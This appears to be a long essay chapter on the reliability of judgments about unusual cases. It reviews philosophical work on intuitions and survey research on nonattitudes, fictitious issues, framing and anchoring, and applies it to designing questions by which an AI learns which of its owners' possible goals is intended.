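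Researchers still dispute how common demographic effects are. The philosopher Joshua Knobe, quoted in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery, 2023), calls it impossible not to be struck by how robust philosophical intuitions are across groups. Stich and Machery reply that he is "seriously mistaken" and has given a misleading picture of the research. The answer matters less for machines than for philosophers. Philosophers assume that there is one truth about knowledge, so if two groups disagree, at least one is wrong. But if South Koreans and Americans differ over the experience machine, both may be correctly reporting what they want. Presentation effects are a problem in both cases, because the same person gives different answers about the same facts.

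### Strange cases with easy answers

Hospital is a problem for Machery because it separates truth and good evidence from the connection to the facts that normally comes with them, yet people agree about it. In one large survey across 23 countries, 70% to 90% of respondents denied that Paul knows, except in one outlying group with a small sample. In another, the figure was 86% in the United States, 88% in India, 91% in Japan and 95% in Brazil. Machery co-authored both surveys and accepts that answers to Gettier cases like this one hardly vary between demographic groups.

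Hawke and Schoonen explain the agreement by splitting the story in two. In the first part, Paul phones a hospital and hears about a different woman, so he has learned nothing about his wife, wherever she is. In the second part, his wife is in another hospital, so a belief that she is in hospital is true. Both parts are ordinary, and people have plenty of practice with situations like the first, such as asking whether Carol eats meat and getting an answer about a different Carol. A person can judge each part separately and combine the verdicts, because nothing in the second part gives a reason to change the verdict on the first.

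They also point out that people often judge well when features that usually occur together don't. A belief backed by good evidence is usually true, but when one turns out to be false, nobody has trouble judging that the person didn't know, because falsehood alone rules out knowledge. Hawke and Schoonen think that a source with no information about the matter also rules it out.

Whether one feature decides the answer is a better guide to difficulty than atypicality alone. When a case separates two features that usually occur together, the question is easy if one of them decides the answer, and hard if both matter and neither is decisive. A cow in the desert is easy to identify because its body settles what it is and the sand is irrelevant. Armstrong's teddy bears are hard to judge because several analogies apply to them and none settles whether they should be made.

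Cappelen instead argues that unusual cases can be very easy to judge. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but people can easily judge whether one is running. Machery had answered that the colour isn't "germane" to that judgment. Cappelen replies that Machery never explains what "germane" means, and that people can also count the orange elephants in a room, where the colour plainly matters. The objection is important because Cappelen's *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* agrees with Machery that judgments about philosophical cases are ordinary judgments that involve no special faculty. If ordinary judgments are mostly reliable, Machery's whole argument depends on the disturbing characteristics to explain why judgments about these cases aren't.

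The elephant cases show that a case can be new to everyone and still be easy, but not that atypical cases are easy. An orange elephant is otherwise a normal elephant, and no judgment about running or counting depends on its being grey. Cappelen thinks his objection also applies to atypicality, but he leaves the argument for this as an exercise for the reader.

Machery (2020) replies in *Responses to Herman Cappelen and Jennifer Nado* that even if Cappelen were right about all three characteristics, Machery would only have picked out the wrong features, and others would still be making the judgments unreliable. This reply protects premise 2, which rests on survey results, but leaves premise 3 open to objection. Without knowing what made judgments about the tested cases unreliable, nobody can say which untested cases have the same problem.

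Machery has also said that an exception such as Hospital does not refute him, because he claims only that the cases philosophers use *tend* to produce mixed or misleading answers, and do so for a reason. He compares them to a brand of eggs, some of which carry salmonella. People would stop buying the brand without waiting to learn which eggs were bad. Hawke and Schoonen instead use the example of a 2017 scare in the Netherlands, when some eggs were found to contain an insecticide. The authorities could publish the serial numbers of the suspect eggs, and people went on eating the others. Hawke and Schoonen think readers can usually tell a mundane case from an exotic one, and they accept a narrower version of Machery's conclusion, that people should suspend judgment about exotic cases such as Truetemp. In *Finding the Bounds of Machery’s Critique*, Akagi (2019) finds Machery's arguments generally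 compelling but also allows that philosophers might learn to identify and build less disturbing cases.

Cases that separate rival interpretations are less likely to be exotic for machines than for philosophers. Philosophers have tested theories of knowledge against ordinary examples for centuries and have dropped or repaired the ones that failed, so the remaining theories probably differ mainly on strange cases. A classifier's rival rules have only had to fit a set of photographs, so many of the cases that separate them are ordinary to people, like the cow in the desert. This advantage shrinks as the program learns, because each answer about an ordinary case rules out the interpretations that get it wrong, and the remaining ones increasingly differ only on cases where people have no experience either. A program's early questions should therefore generally be easier for people to answer than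 its later ones.

### Whether the argument defeats itself

Several critics argue that Machery cannot consistently believe his own premises. According to Dixon, premises 1 and 4 either are general claims about what knowledge requires, which Machery says philosophers cannot establish, or rest on the kind of case he tells them to ignore. Everyday examples don't clearly support them. In one version of a story that John Turri used in a study, Alvin is very unreliable at remembering directions but takes the correct turning to a pharmacy. Of the people who read this version, 77% said that he knew he should turn there. If the public accepts that an unreliable person's correct belief can be knowledge, premise 1 is not obvious. Strohminger, in a review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, argues that Machery's judgment that certain survey answers are unreliable is also a judgment about a case,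 at least on his own broad definition. If he narrows the definition, his ban covers much less of philosophy than he intends.

These objections may defeat Machery's general scepticism, but the survey results would still be as much of a problem for a machine. If people's choices about the experience machine depend on where the story begins, an engineer can see without a theory of knowledge that a single version of the question cannot show what they value.

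One of Dixon's examples is useful to an engineer, though. Ashley, a singer, identifies pitches by ear correctly 45% of the time. She is unreliable by Machery's definition, but with twelve notes to choose from, guessing would be right only about 8% of the time. If her mistakes are spread evenly over the other notes, each answer provides about 0.69 bits of information, almost as much as the best question in the earlier table. The usefulness of an unreliable answer depends on how much more accurate it is than guessing. With only two options, an answer that is right 45% of the time provides almost no information.

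### Whether people can tell when their answers are shaky

According to *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026), critics of the method of cases contend that nobody can reliably tell before testing which cases will produce unstable answers. The psychologist Jennifer Wright disagrees. In *On intuitional stability* (2010), she used two studies to argue that people's judgments about particular cases are often stable and that people have some introspective awareness of which ones are. If she is right, a program could ask for a confidence rating with each answer and set aside the doubtful ones.

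According to Hawke and Schoonen's summary, Machery replies that Wright's later findings support only half of this. Low confidence predicts an unstable judgment, but it does not follow that high confidence predicts a stable one. Suppose a person answers 100 strange questions and would change 40 of the answers if the questions came in a different order. The person feels unsure about 20 answers, all among those 40. Every doubtful answer is then unstable, but so are 20 of the 80 confident ones. Discarding the doubtful answers would improve the data but leave those 20 unstable answers, with nothing to mark them as unstable.

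Confidence, too, is evidence only of how stable an answer is. Someone who compares the teddy bears only to pets may feel sure and give the same answer every time. People who notice the competing comparisons will probably feel less sure, even though they understand the case better.

### Cases with no answer to report

Machery and most of his critics assume that a strange case has a right answer, even if people may not find it. An older line of thought suggests that some cases have none. In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", the Vienna Circle philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what people would say about a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. He also imagined an apparent cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. The way people use the words "gold" and "cat" doesn't settle whether they apply in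 these cases. Waismann called this *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already waver over actual heaps, which a stricter definition would fix. "Gold" is precise enough for everything people have met so far, but no definition of it can cover possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly argues in section 142 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the use of a word is clear in normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes what to say. His example is weighing a lump of cheese to set its price, which would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. The practice depends on a regularity that nobody had to mention while it held. The old definition of death also depended on such a regularity, since a stopped heart did not start again.

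W. V. Quine applied this idea to philosophers' own methods in a 1972 review of a book that used science-fiction stories to work out what makes someone the same person over time. He objected that asking what words logically require in unprecedented circumstances assumes they have a force beyond what past needs have given them. If he is right, competent judges may disagree about such a story because the question has no correct answer.

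Unreliable judges and unsettled concepts can produce the same survey results, since in both cases answers may vary with order and wording. *The Reliability of Case Judgments*, an essay written partly in reply to Machery, proposes a way to tell them apart. It suggests that a word refers to a kind of thing if and only if its users would probably apply it to all and only things of that kind under ideal conditions. Those conditions are clear thinking, plenty of time and access to all the evidence the users consider relevant. People who classify dolphins as fish would correct themselves if they knew more biology, so their first answers were mistakes. If answers would stay unstable even under ideal conditions, there is no fact about which answer is correct.

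The essay admits that its argument is partly circular, because it uses philosophical reasoning to defend philosophical reasoning. Nobody can create ideal conditions, so researchers can only improve the existing ones and see how people's answers change. Hawke and Schoonen mention a study by Turri in which judgments of Gettier cases converged much more readily when the story's structure was presented more clearly. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from confusion. If a person's answers remain as scattered as before despite better information and more time, it becomes more likely that their concept is unsettled, although a bias that survives reflection could have the same effect.

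The remedies for an unreliable judge and an unsettled concept are different. If the judge is unreliable, one can get closer to an existing answer by explaining the case better, breaking it into parts, allowing more time or asking several people whose mistakes are independent. If the concept is unsettled, there is no answer yet, and the average of a thousand replies would only record which comparisons came to mind most often. Someone has to decide how to extend the concept by considering the effects the decision will have. When ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, a Harvard committee proposed in 1968 to treat permanent loss of brain function as death. The committee defended the new criterion partly by its consequences for families, hospitals and transplant surgery. A program that treated such a decision as a discovery would wrongly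 conclude that people had meant this by "death" all along.

People can be sure what they want even when they are unsure whether a word applies. A person may have no idea whether to call Waismann's gigantic animal a cat and still be certain that it should not live in the house. When a program needs to know what somebody wants done, uncertainty about a word matters only if the person's wishes depend on whether the word applies, as they do when someone wants to avoid harming anything that counts as a person.

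### Separating two interpretations with an ordinary case

A designer should therefore look for the most ordinary case where the interpretations differ, preferably one in which a single feature decides the answer. Suppose, in Armstrong's company example, that an AI has learned from past business decisions that its owners want either a higher share price or better-off shareholders, but cannot tell which. The teddy bears separate the two goals because they ruin the company but leave each shareholder with something rare. However, the case also involves brain tissue, sentience, prestige and companionship, none of which the AI needs to bring up to ask which goal the owners have.

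Dividends separate the same two interpretations. Suppose the shares trade at $50 and the company has spare cash worth $10 a share. If it pays out the cash, the price falls to about $40 and shareholders receive $10 a share. If it spends the cash on buying a rival worth half that amount, the price falls to about $45.

| Decision | Share price | Cash received per share | Shareholder's total per share |
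|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out the cash | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| Buy the rival | $45 | $0 | $45 |

In one such case, an AI must choose whether a company buys a rival or pays out its cash to shareholders. An AI whose goal is the highest share price will buy the rival, while one whose goal is to make shareholders better off will pay out the cash. Leaving taxes aside, any shareholder can say which is preferable. The case is atypical in Machery's sense because it separates the share price from the shareholders' gain, but investors see this happen whenever a company pays a large dividend. The designer can check for entanglement by changing the company's name and industry, which should not change the answer.

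The reply rules out one interpretation but not others. "Better off in money" and "better off overall" both favor the dividend, so the AI cannot yet conclude that shareholders would accept a rare bear in place of their savings. The designer can separate those two interpretations with another familiar case, such as a choice between a cash payment and a discount on the company's products, and then keep changing one feature at a time. Hawke and Schoonen's method of judging the parts separately will partly help the designer answer the question about the bears.

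It works for Hospital because the first part settles the verdict whatever happens in the second. The remaining question about the bears is whether to make a partly sentient companion out of human brain tissue at all. That question has familiar parts, but none of them settles it. Someone could have clear views on keeping pets, employing servants and using donated tissue without having any view about the bears.

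## Checking whether respondents hold any opinion

People who have no opinion on a matter may still answer a question about it. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. A program that receives one cannot distinguish it from an answer that reflects a real opinion.

### Converse's three interviews

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between answers two years apart, where 1 means that everyone kept their position and 0 means that the first answer did not help predict the second.

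Converse proposed that some people hold fixed views on an issue and the rest answer at random. He found that the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers just as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had simply been changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors, because opinions would have had longer to drift.

Researchers can test this model by interviewing the same people three times. Suppose 25% of people have fixed views and 75% toss a coin at each interview. Half of the coin-tossers, or 37.5% of everyone, will change sides between the first two interviews, and their third answers should be unrelated to their second. The remaining 62.5% will include everyone with a fixed view. People with fixed views make up 40% of this group, so the correlation between the group's second and third answers should be 0.4.

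Converse tested the model on whether the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". The correlation between answers in the first two interviews was 0.24. From this, his model predicted later correlations of 0.00 for people who had changed sides and 0.47 for those who had not. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question. His other questions fitted the model less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

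### Vague questions and torn respondents

Other political scientists, including Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, argued that most people did have stable opinions and that the questions were too vague to measure them. The question about power and housing is easy to criticize on these grounds. Smith imagines a mild liberal who wants private power companies with a strong regulator, and private housing with some public housing for the poor. This person could agree with the statement one day, because it favors private ownership, and disagree the next, because it leaves out the regulator and the public housing.

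Vague wording does not fully explain why people's answers change. Converse found that answers were much more stable among people who had brought up the subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. He later compared how people rated two senators on the same scale, in questions that differed only in the senator's name. Ratings of Edward Kennedy two years apart had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the less famous Henry Jackson.

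Converse's model is too simple as well. If people who changed sides were only guessing, their answers should have been unrelated to their views on related issues. Smith found a weak association, which averaged about 0.1 on domestic issues, compared with 0.4 for people who had not changed sides. He concludes that opinions lie on a continuum from guesses to settled convictions.

In a footnote, Converse mentions another possibility, that people understood the question but were torn. He calls this absurd for the power and housing question, because the wording would have had to leave one group certain and everyone else evenly torn. But people can be torn and still lean one way. In a hypothetical population where nobody is certain and nobody guesses, half the people might lean each way, and each person might have a 75% chance of giving the answer they lean towards each time they are asked.

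| Result | 25% have fixed views, 75% toss a coin | Everyone leans one way and answers accordingly 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Same side in three interviews | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Third answer matches the second, among people who changed sides | 50% | 50% |
| Same side in four interviews | 34.4% | 32.0% |

Three interviews cannot distinguish these two populations, and four barely can. At least in this simple case, Converse's test would give the same result whether most people had no opinion or everyone had a weak one. The difference matters for a program meant to learn people's preferences. It should ignore three-quarters of the respondents in the first population, if it can identify them, but in the second it could learn every respondent's preference by asking more than once.

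### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) criticise both Converse and his opponents for assuming that a person ordinarily has a single attitude to an issue. They argue that most people have reasons, which they call *considerations*, on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, people average only the considerations that come to mind. Which ones do is partly chance, though people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently. Somebody who rarely thinks about the issue may answer from a single consideration.

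One survey respondent, a teacher, strongly favored more government spending when interviewed in May, saying the country faced a crisis in education. A month later the teacher wanted spending cuts, saying government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers were sincere, and the teacher may not have noticed any conflict between them.

The interviews were part of a 1987 study that questioned 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Half the participants answered each policy question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. The others first said what came to mind when they considered each side, and then answered. Between 36% and 48% of the first group showed signs of conflict, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of the second. Many people evidently have opposing considerations that a quick question does not bring out.

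People's answers also tended to match the considerations they mentioned. The correlation was about 0.7 for those who explained their answers afterwards and 0.4 for those who discussed their considerations before answering. Zaller and Feldman think errors in recording the answers caused much of this gap, though people who explain an answer they have just given may also be defending it. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that the correlations alone do not prove that the considerations produced the answers.

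If they are right, ordinary psychology can explain the second population in the table. Three-quarters of each person's considerations favor one side, and each person answers based on the first consideration that comes to mind. Such a person gives the same answer twice 62.5% of the time. Someone who instead went with the majority of three considerations would do so 74% of the time, or 81% with five, provided that each consideration came to mind independently.

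A shareholder who has never had a reason to weigh the competing comparisons for the teddy bears is probably at the bottom of this range. Their answer may then be a constructed preference, which is one that a person forms while answering the question.

### Opinions about things that do not exist

Panel studies take years and do not show which respondents were guessing. A faster method is to ask about something nobody can have an opinion on. In 1980 George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati reported asking local residents about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. According to Smith, 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26% to 31% gave opinions.

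Far fewer people give an opinion on an unfamiliar issue when the interviewer makes it acceptable to have none. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a 1983 experiment by Bishop's group, an explicit "don't know" option reduced the share who gave opinions from around 30% to 10%. In another of the group's experiments, described by HuffPost, the share fell from 24% to 4% when people could say they hadn't thought much about the issue.

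Andersen and colleagues ran a similar test online in Germany. They asked 1,288 people whether their opinion of each of 14 organisations, eight real and six invented, was mostly positive or mostly negative. Half the participants saw a "don't know" button. The others could skip a question by clicking "continue", but the researchers did not tell them this. The figures in the table are for the invented organisations and are sums of rounded percentages.

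| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion without the button | Gave an opinion with the button | Positive share of opinions without the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% | 80% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 83% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 50% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 66% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 66% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 40% | 7% | 58% |

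The button helped least with the most suggestive name. The name "Herbert Schmaar Foundation" doesn't indicate what the organisation does, and almost everyone declined to judge it when the button was available. "Environmental Court" sounds like something a person could approve of, and most people still gave an opinion. The button may therefore not help much with strange cases. A description of the teddy bears is full of suggestive details, so respondents may rarely feel that they have nothing to go on.

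### Why the errors do not cancel out

Respondents inferred from each invented organisation's name what it did, and judged that. They were mostly positive about an agency that seemed to help people on the coast and evenly divided about one that seemed to promote nuclear power. If they had answered at random, opinions of every organisation would have split about evenly.

Schuman and Presser had seen something similar. About two-thirds of the people who gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act, one of their two bills, supported it, and many respondents speculated aloud about what a bill might do. As Smith reconstructs it, people supported the other bill, the Monetary Control Act, because they supported efforts to curb inflation and assumed from the name that the Act was one. It actually dealt with bank regulation, so their answers were reasonably good evidence of their views on inflation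 but worthless as evidence about the Act.

Respondents can also infer a question's meaning from the political parties it mentions. HuffPost and the polling company YouGov asked about the Public Affairs Act again in 2013, in an online survey that offered "unsure" as a reply. Of the respondents who read only that "some people" wanted to repeal the Act, 15% gave an opinion. Among those who read that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. Among those who read that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. When asked to choose a description of the Act, 64% of respondents were unsure, and 11% thought that it would reduce lavish fundraising by politicians.

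A program that questions many people can handle random answers much better than answers inferred from the question's wording. Suppose that everyone with a real view says "yes" 95% of the time if interpretation A is right and 5% of the time if B is right, but only a quarter of respondents have a view. If the others toss coins, about 61% of all replies will be "yes" under A and 39% under B. Each reply now provides only 0.04 bits of information instead of 0.71, but the majority answer in a large sample will still indicate the right interpretation. If the wording instead leads everyone without a view to say "yes", about 99% of replies will be "yes" under A and 76% under B. The majority then says "yes" under both interpretations, so asking more people increases the program's confidence without improving its accuracy.

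Researchers disagree about how much thought goes into such answers. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that 10% to 15% of respondents in Britain gave opinions on invented issues. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so, while those who knew more about politics were less likely. Sturgis and Smith (Patten Smith, not the Smith who wrote *Nonattitudes*) conclude that respondents actively look for the likely meaning of the question. Andersen and colleagues found that faster answers were more likely to be opinions about things that did not exist. They think that people pick up cues from a name but hardly deliberate, at least online, where there is no interviewer to impress. On either view, the wording pushes many people in the same direction.

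### Screening answers about a strange case

These findings suggest four checks for a designer who wants to ask shareholders about the bears. The first is to let shareholders say they have no opinion before asking them for one. *The causes of no opinion responses to attitude measures in surveys* (2002) describes the assumption behind such filters, which is that people who have a real opinion know it and can readily report it. Zaller and Feldman's example of the teacher casts doubt on this assumption, and people who decline to answer often have something to report. In the American election surveys of 1956 and 1960, 34% and 41% of the replies that took no side came from people who were undecided or said that it depended. On the question about power and housing, 23% of the undecided had been to college, compared with 4% of those who said they had no opinion.

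Survey designers should offer separate replies for "I haven't thought about this" and "I can see good reasons on both sides". A respondent who chooses the second may be reporting that the two sides seem nearly equal, which is useful to know.

People who say they have no opinion may still have one. Smith studied people who opted out of a question about school integration in 1956. Their answers in 1958 and 1960 correlated at 0.41, not far below the 0.56 for people who had taken a side in 1956. Some may have formed an opinion in the meantime, but others probably already had one. If filters removed only empty answers, the remaining answers should also fit people's other opinions much better. In a 1978 experiment in which people rated how liberal or conservative they were, filtering raised the correlations by an average of only 0.025.

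Some people who have an opinion opt out to save effort, especially if they expect an answer to lead to more questions. Survey designers can weaken this incentive by asking a follow-up question of about the same length after every reply, including an opt-out.

The second check is a decoy, a question about something that does not exist. The designer might include an invented trade body when asking shareholders what they think of real ones. The German results show that the choice of name strongly affects how many people give an opinion. Few people would claim an opinion about a bland decoy such as the Herbert Schmaar Foundation, which would make the sample look careful, so the decoy needs to be about as suggestive as the real question. The designer also has to tell people about the deception afterwards, as Andersen and colleagues did. This may make them suspicious of later questions that describe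 strange but serious possibilities.

A decoy is better for estimating how readily a group invents opinions than for excluding individuals. Someone who declines to judge an invented trade body may still make up an opinion about the bears, and someone who gives an opinion on it may have firm views about the use of human tissue. If Sturgis and Smith's result holds for other subjects, excluding everyone who gives an opinion on the decoy would remove many of the people most interested in the matter.

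The third check is to ask people to explain the case in their own words before they judge it. This addresses the mistake about the Monetary Control Act, because a respondent who thinks the Act is about inflation will say so. Without this check, misunderstandings can go unnoticed. In one American study that Smith describes, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it.

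It is difficult to decide how much people need to know. Smith points out that a believer in free markets can oppose a higher minimum wage without knowing the current rate. Similarly, a shareholder who objects to any use of human brain tissue does not need to remember what happened to the share price. The designer should therefore discard an answer only if the misunderstanding could have changed it. Even someone who describes the bears accurately may have no opinion on whether the company should make them.

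The last check is how long people take to answer. In the German experiment, the average reply took about three seconds. Each extra second beyond a person's usual time lowered the probability of an opinion about an invented organisation by only about one percentage point, which is too little to judge a single answer by. Fast replies to real questions are also ambiguous. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Using Fictitious Issues to Investigate Cognitive Processes in Surveys* that they can come from people who make no effort or from people with strong opinions that come to mind at once. Times are more useful for spotting people who cannot have read the question. At 250 words a minute, a 150-word description of the bears takes 36 seconds to read, so a verdict given after five seconds cannot be based on the full description.

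A respondent can pass all four checks and still base an answer on a single momentary thought. The teacher who wanted more spending in May and less in June understood the question and took it seriously both times, so would probably have passed both times.

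## Wording the question

The wording of a question affects which reasons come to mind when people answer it. When a change of wording changes the answer but not the facts described, psychologists call it a *framing effect*. They take such effects as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering, since people who already knew what they wanted could give the same answer under any wording.

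Anyone who writes a question to resolve an ambiguity has to decide how people will reply, how to describe the options, which numbers to mention and what to ask beforehand. Each decision can change the answer.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both would pay about $3.95 on average. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

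People who prefer one bet to another should also put a higher price on it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. A program that inferred the students' preferences from their choices would show them liking the two types of bet about equally, because they chose the safer one 51% of the time. If it used their prices instead, it would show them preferring the riskier bet in 88% of cases.

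Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little to allow for the chance of losing. On average, the students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above what the bets were worth. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds matter more. One participant in a later experiment said his view of the riskier bet changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

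The researchers also checked whether carelessness could explain the results. Suppose that a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability $p$, and that choosing and pricing each sometimes give the opposite of the true preference. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which both methods favor the safer bet and $d$ the share in which both favor the riskier one. Let $b$ be the share in which people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and $c$ the share with the opposite mismatch. The error rates then cancel out, which leaves

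$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

The students' answers gave $a = 0.085$, $b = 0.425$, $c = 0.031$ and $d = 0.459$, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, so this model cannot produce the results at any error rate. Asking the students again and averaging their answers would therefore not have removed the conflict.

People also reversed their preferences when real money was at stake. Fourteen students made each choice and set each price three times, knowing they would play the bets for cash on a roulette wheel. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. In another experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. Reversals were less common, but 46 of the students made the predicted mistake at a higher rate than the opposite one. Lichtenstein and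 Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, kept the form of the reply the same and changed the description. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose a program that would save 200 people over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read the same programs described by the number of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain program, under which 400 people would die.

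If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the starting point from which people judge an outcome. Saving 200 lives sounds like a gain, so people prefer to secure it, while 400 deaths sound like a loss, so people will gamble to avoid it. The researchers found the same reversal among physicians.

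The effect is real but probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 2014 with 6,271 people in 36 samples. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in 1981, or a gap of nearly 30 percentage points instead of 50. The effect hardly varied between countries, or between laboratory and online samples.

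The pandemic of 2020 made the subject much more familiar. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) reports that 1,000 Americans answered a version of the problem about easing COVID-19 restrictions that autumn. The gap was only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that Gaines collected showed effects at least as large as Klein and colleagues' figure, so his result may not mean that people resist framing once they have thought about a subject. In his own data, the gap was 20 points among people who knew somebody who had died of the disease and 6 points among those who did not, although the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion. Gaines had also repeated the figure of 600 in the version about saving lives, which made it easier to see that the options were equivalent.

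Gaines gave a third group both descriptions, which a designer might do to avoid the problem, especially as "200 will be saved" does not say what happens to everyone else. The certain option was more popular with this group than with either group that saw one description, so the fuller wording did not give a result halfway between the two.

### What people see first

A number in a question can change the answer even when it has nothing to do with the subject. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes an experiment in which 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each product, and then gave the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of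 $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The random number served as an *anchor*, a figure that people's estimates move towards.

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product was better but not what either was worth to them. Ariely and his colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. The first price is partly arbitrary, and people then set later prices to fit it.

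In one experiment, 132 participants listened through headphones to a sample of an unpleasant noise, something with no market price. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. When the participants named their own prices, those who had heard the lower figure asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had heard the higher one asked for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. The difference between the groups lasted through nine rounds, even though people kept hearing the noise.

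A program that checked these answers only for consistency would find almost nothing wrong. It would correctly record that people dislike the noise and dislike a minute of it more than ten seconds, but it would also wrongly record that they know their price for listening to it.

Later research casts doubt on how easily a random number can influence people's valuations. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, then asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it. The number they rolled had no detectable effect on the price they asked for afterwards. The researchers also reviewed 19 studies that used real payments. Anchors affected valuations when they were informative or when people could have mistaken them for information, and the effect was somewhat stronger for unfamiliar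 goods. Anchors had no effect when people could see that the number was random, although only two of the studies met that condition. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports a large average effect, but a smaller one or none for random numbers.

On this evidence, anchoring may come mostly from people's reasonable assumption that whoever asked the question chose the number for a reason. A designer still can't assume that anchors are harmless. If a program asks shareholders whether they would accept a teddy bear in place of $10,000, they can't know that it chose the figure to distinguish between two hypotheses. They may take the figure as a hint about what the bear is worth, particularly since they have no idea themselves.

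An earlier question can also influence the answer to a later one. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes five studies in which 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death cases. In one pair, a patient wants to end his life in the hospital so that surgeons can use his organs to save two other people. He has multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Across the studies, answers to one case in each pair stayed much the same in either order, while answers to the other depended on which case came first. In some pairs the second verdict moved away from the first, so a wish to appear consistent cannot be the whole explanation. Drawing attention to the facts that seemed responsible for the effect did not reproduce it. Designers should therefore test every question for order effects, because stable answers to one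 question are not evidence that answers to the one next to it are stable.

### Asking the public to price nature

Since the 1960s, economists have used a method called *contingent valuation*, in which they ask members of the public what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a clean lake or the survival of a species. The question is unfamiliar because few respondents have ever had to value such things in money.

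The method became the subject of a legal fight after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The state commissioned a survey asking American households whether they would pay a one-time tax to prevent another such spill. Researchers estimated that households would pay $2.8 billion in total, most of it from people who would never visit the area. Exxon paid for research into whether such estimates were meaningful.

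In the best-known of these studies, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil with nets, to keep migrating birds from landing in the oil and dying. The nets would save 2,000 birds a year in one version, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in the third. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

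Economists call this *scope insensitivity*. People may picture a single bird covered in oil and pay according to how bad they feel about it, or they may decide on a suitable donation to a good cause. If either is true, the survey is a poor guide to how much they value birds. Critics point out that the survey also described the deaths as a share of all the birds in the region, under 1% in the first two versions and about 2% in the third. Respondents who noticed the percentages could reasonably have treated all three losses as small.

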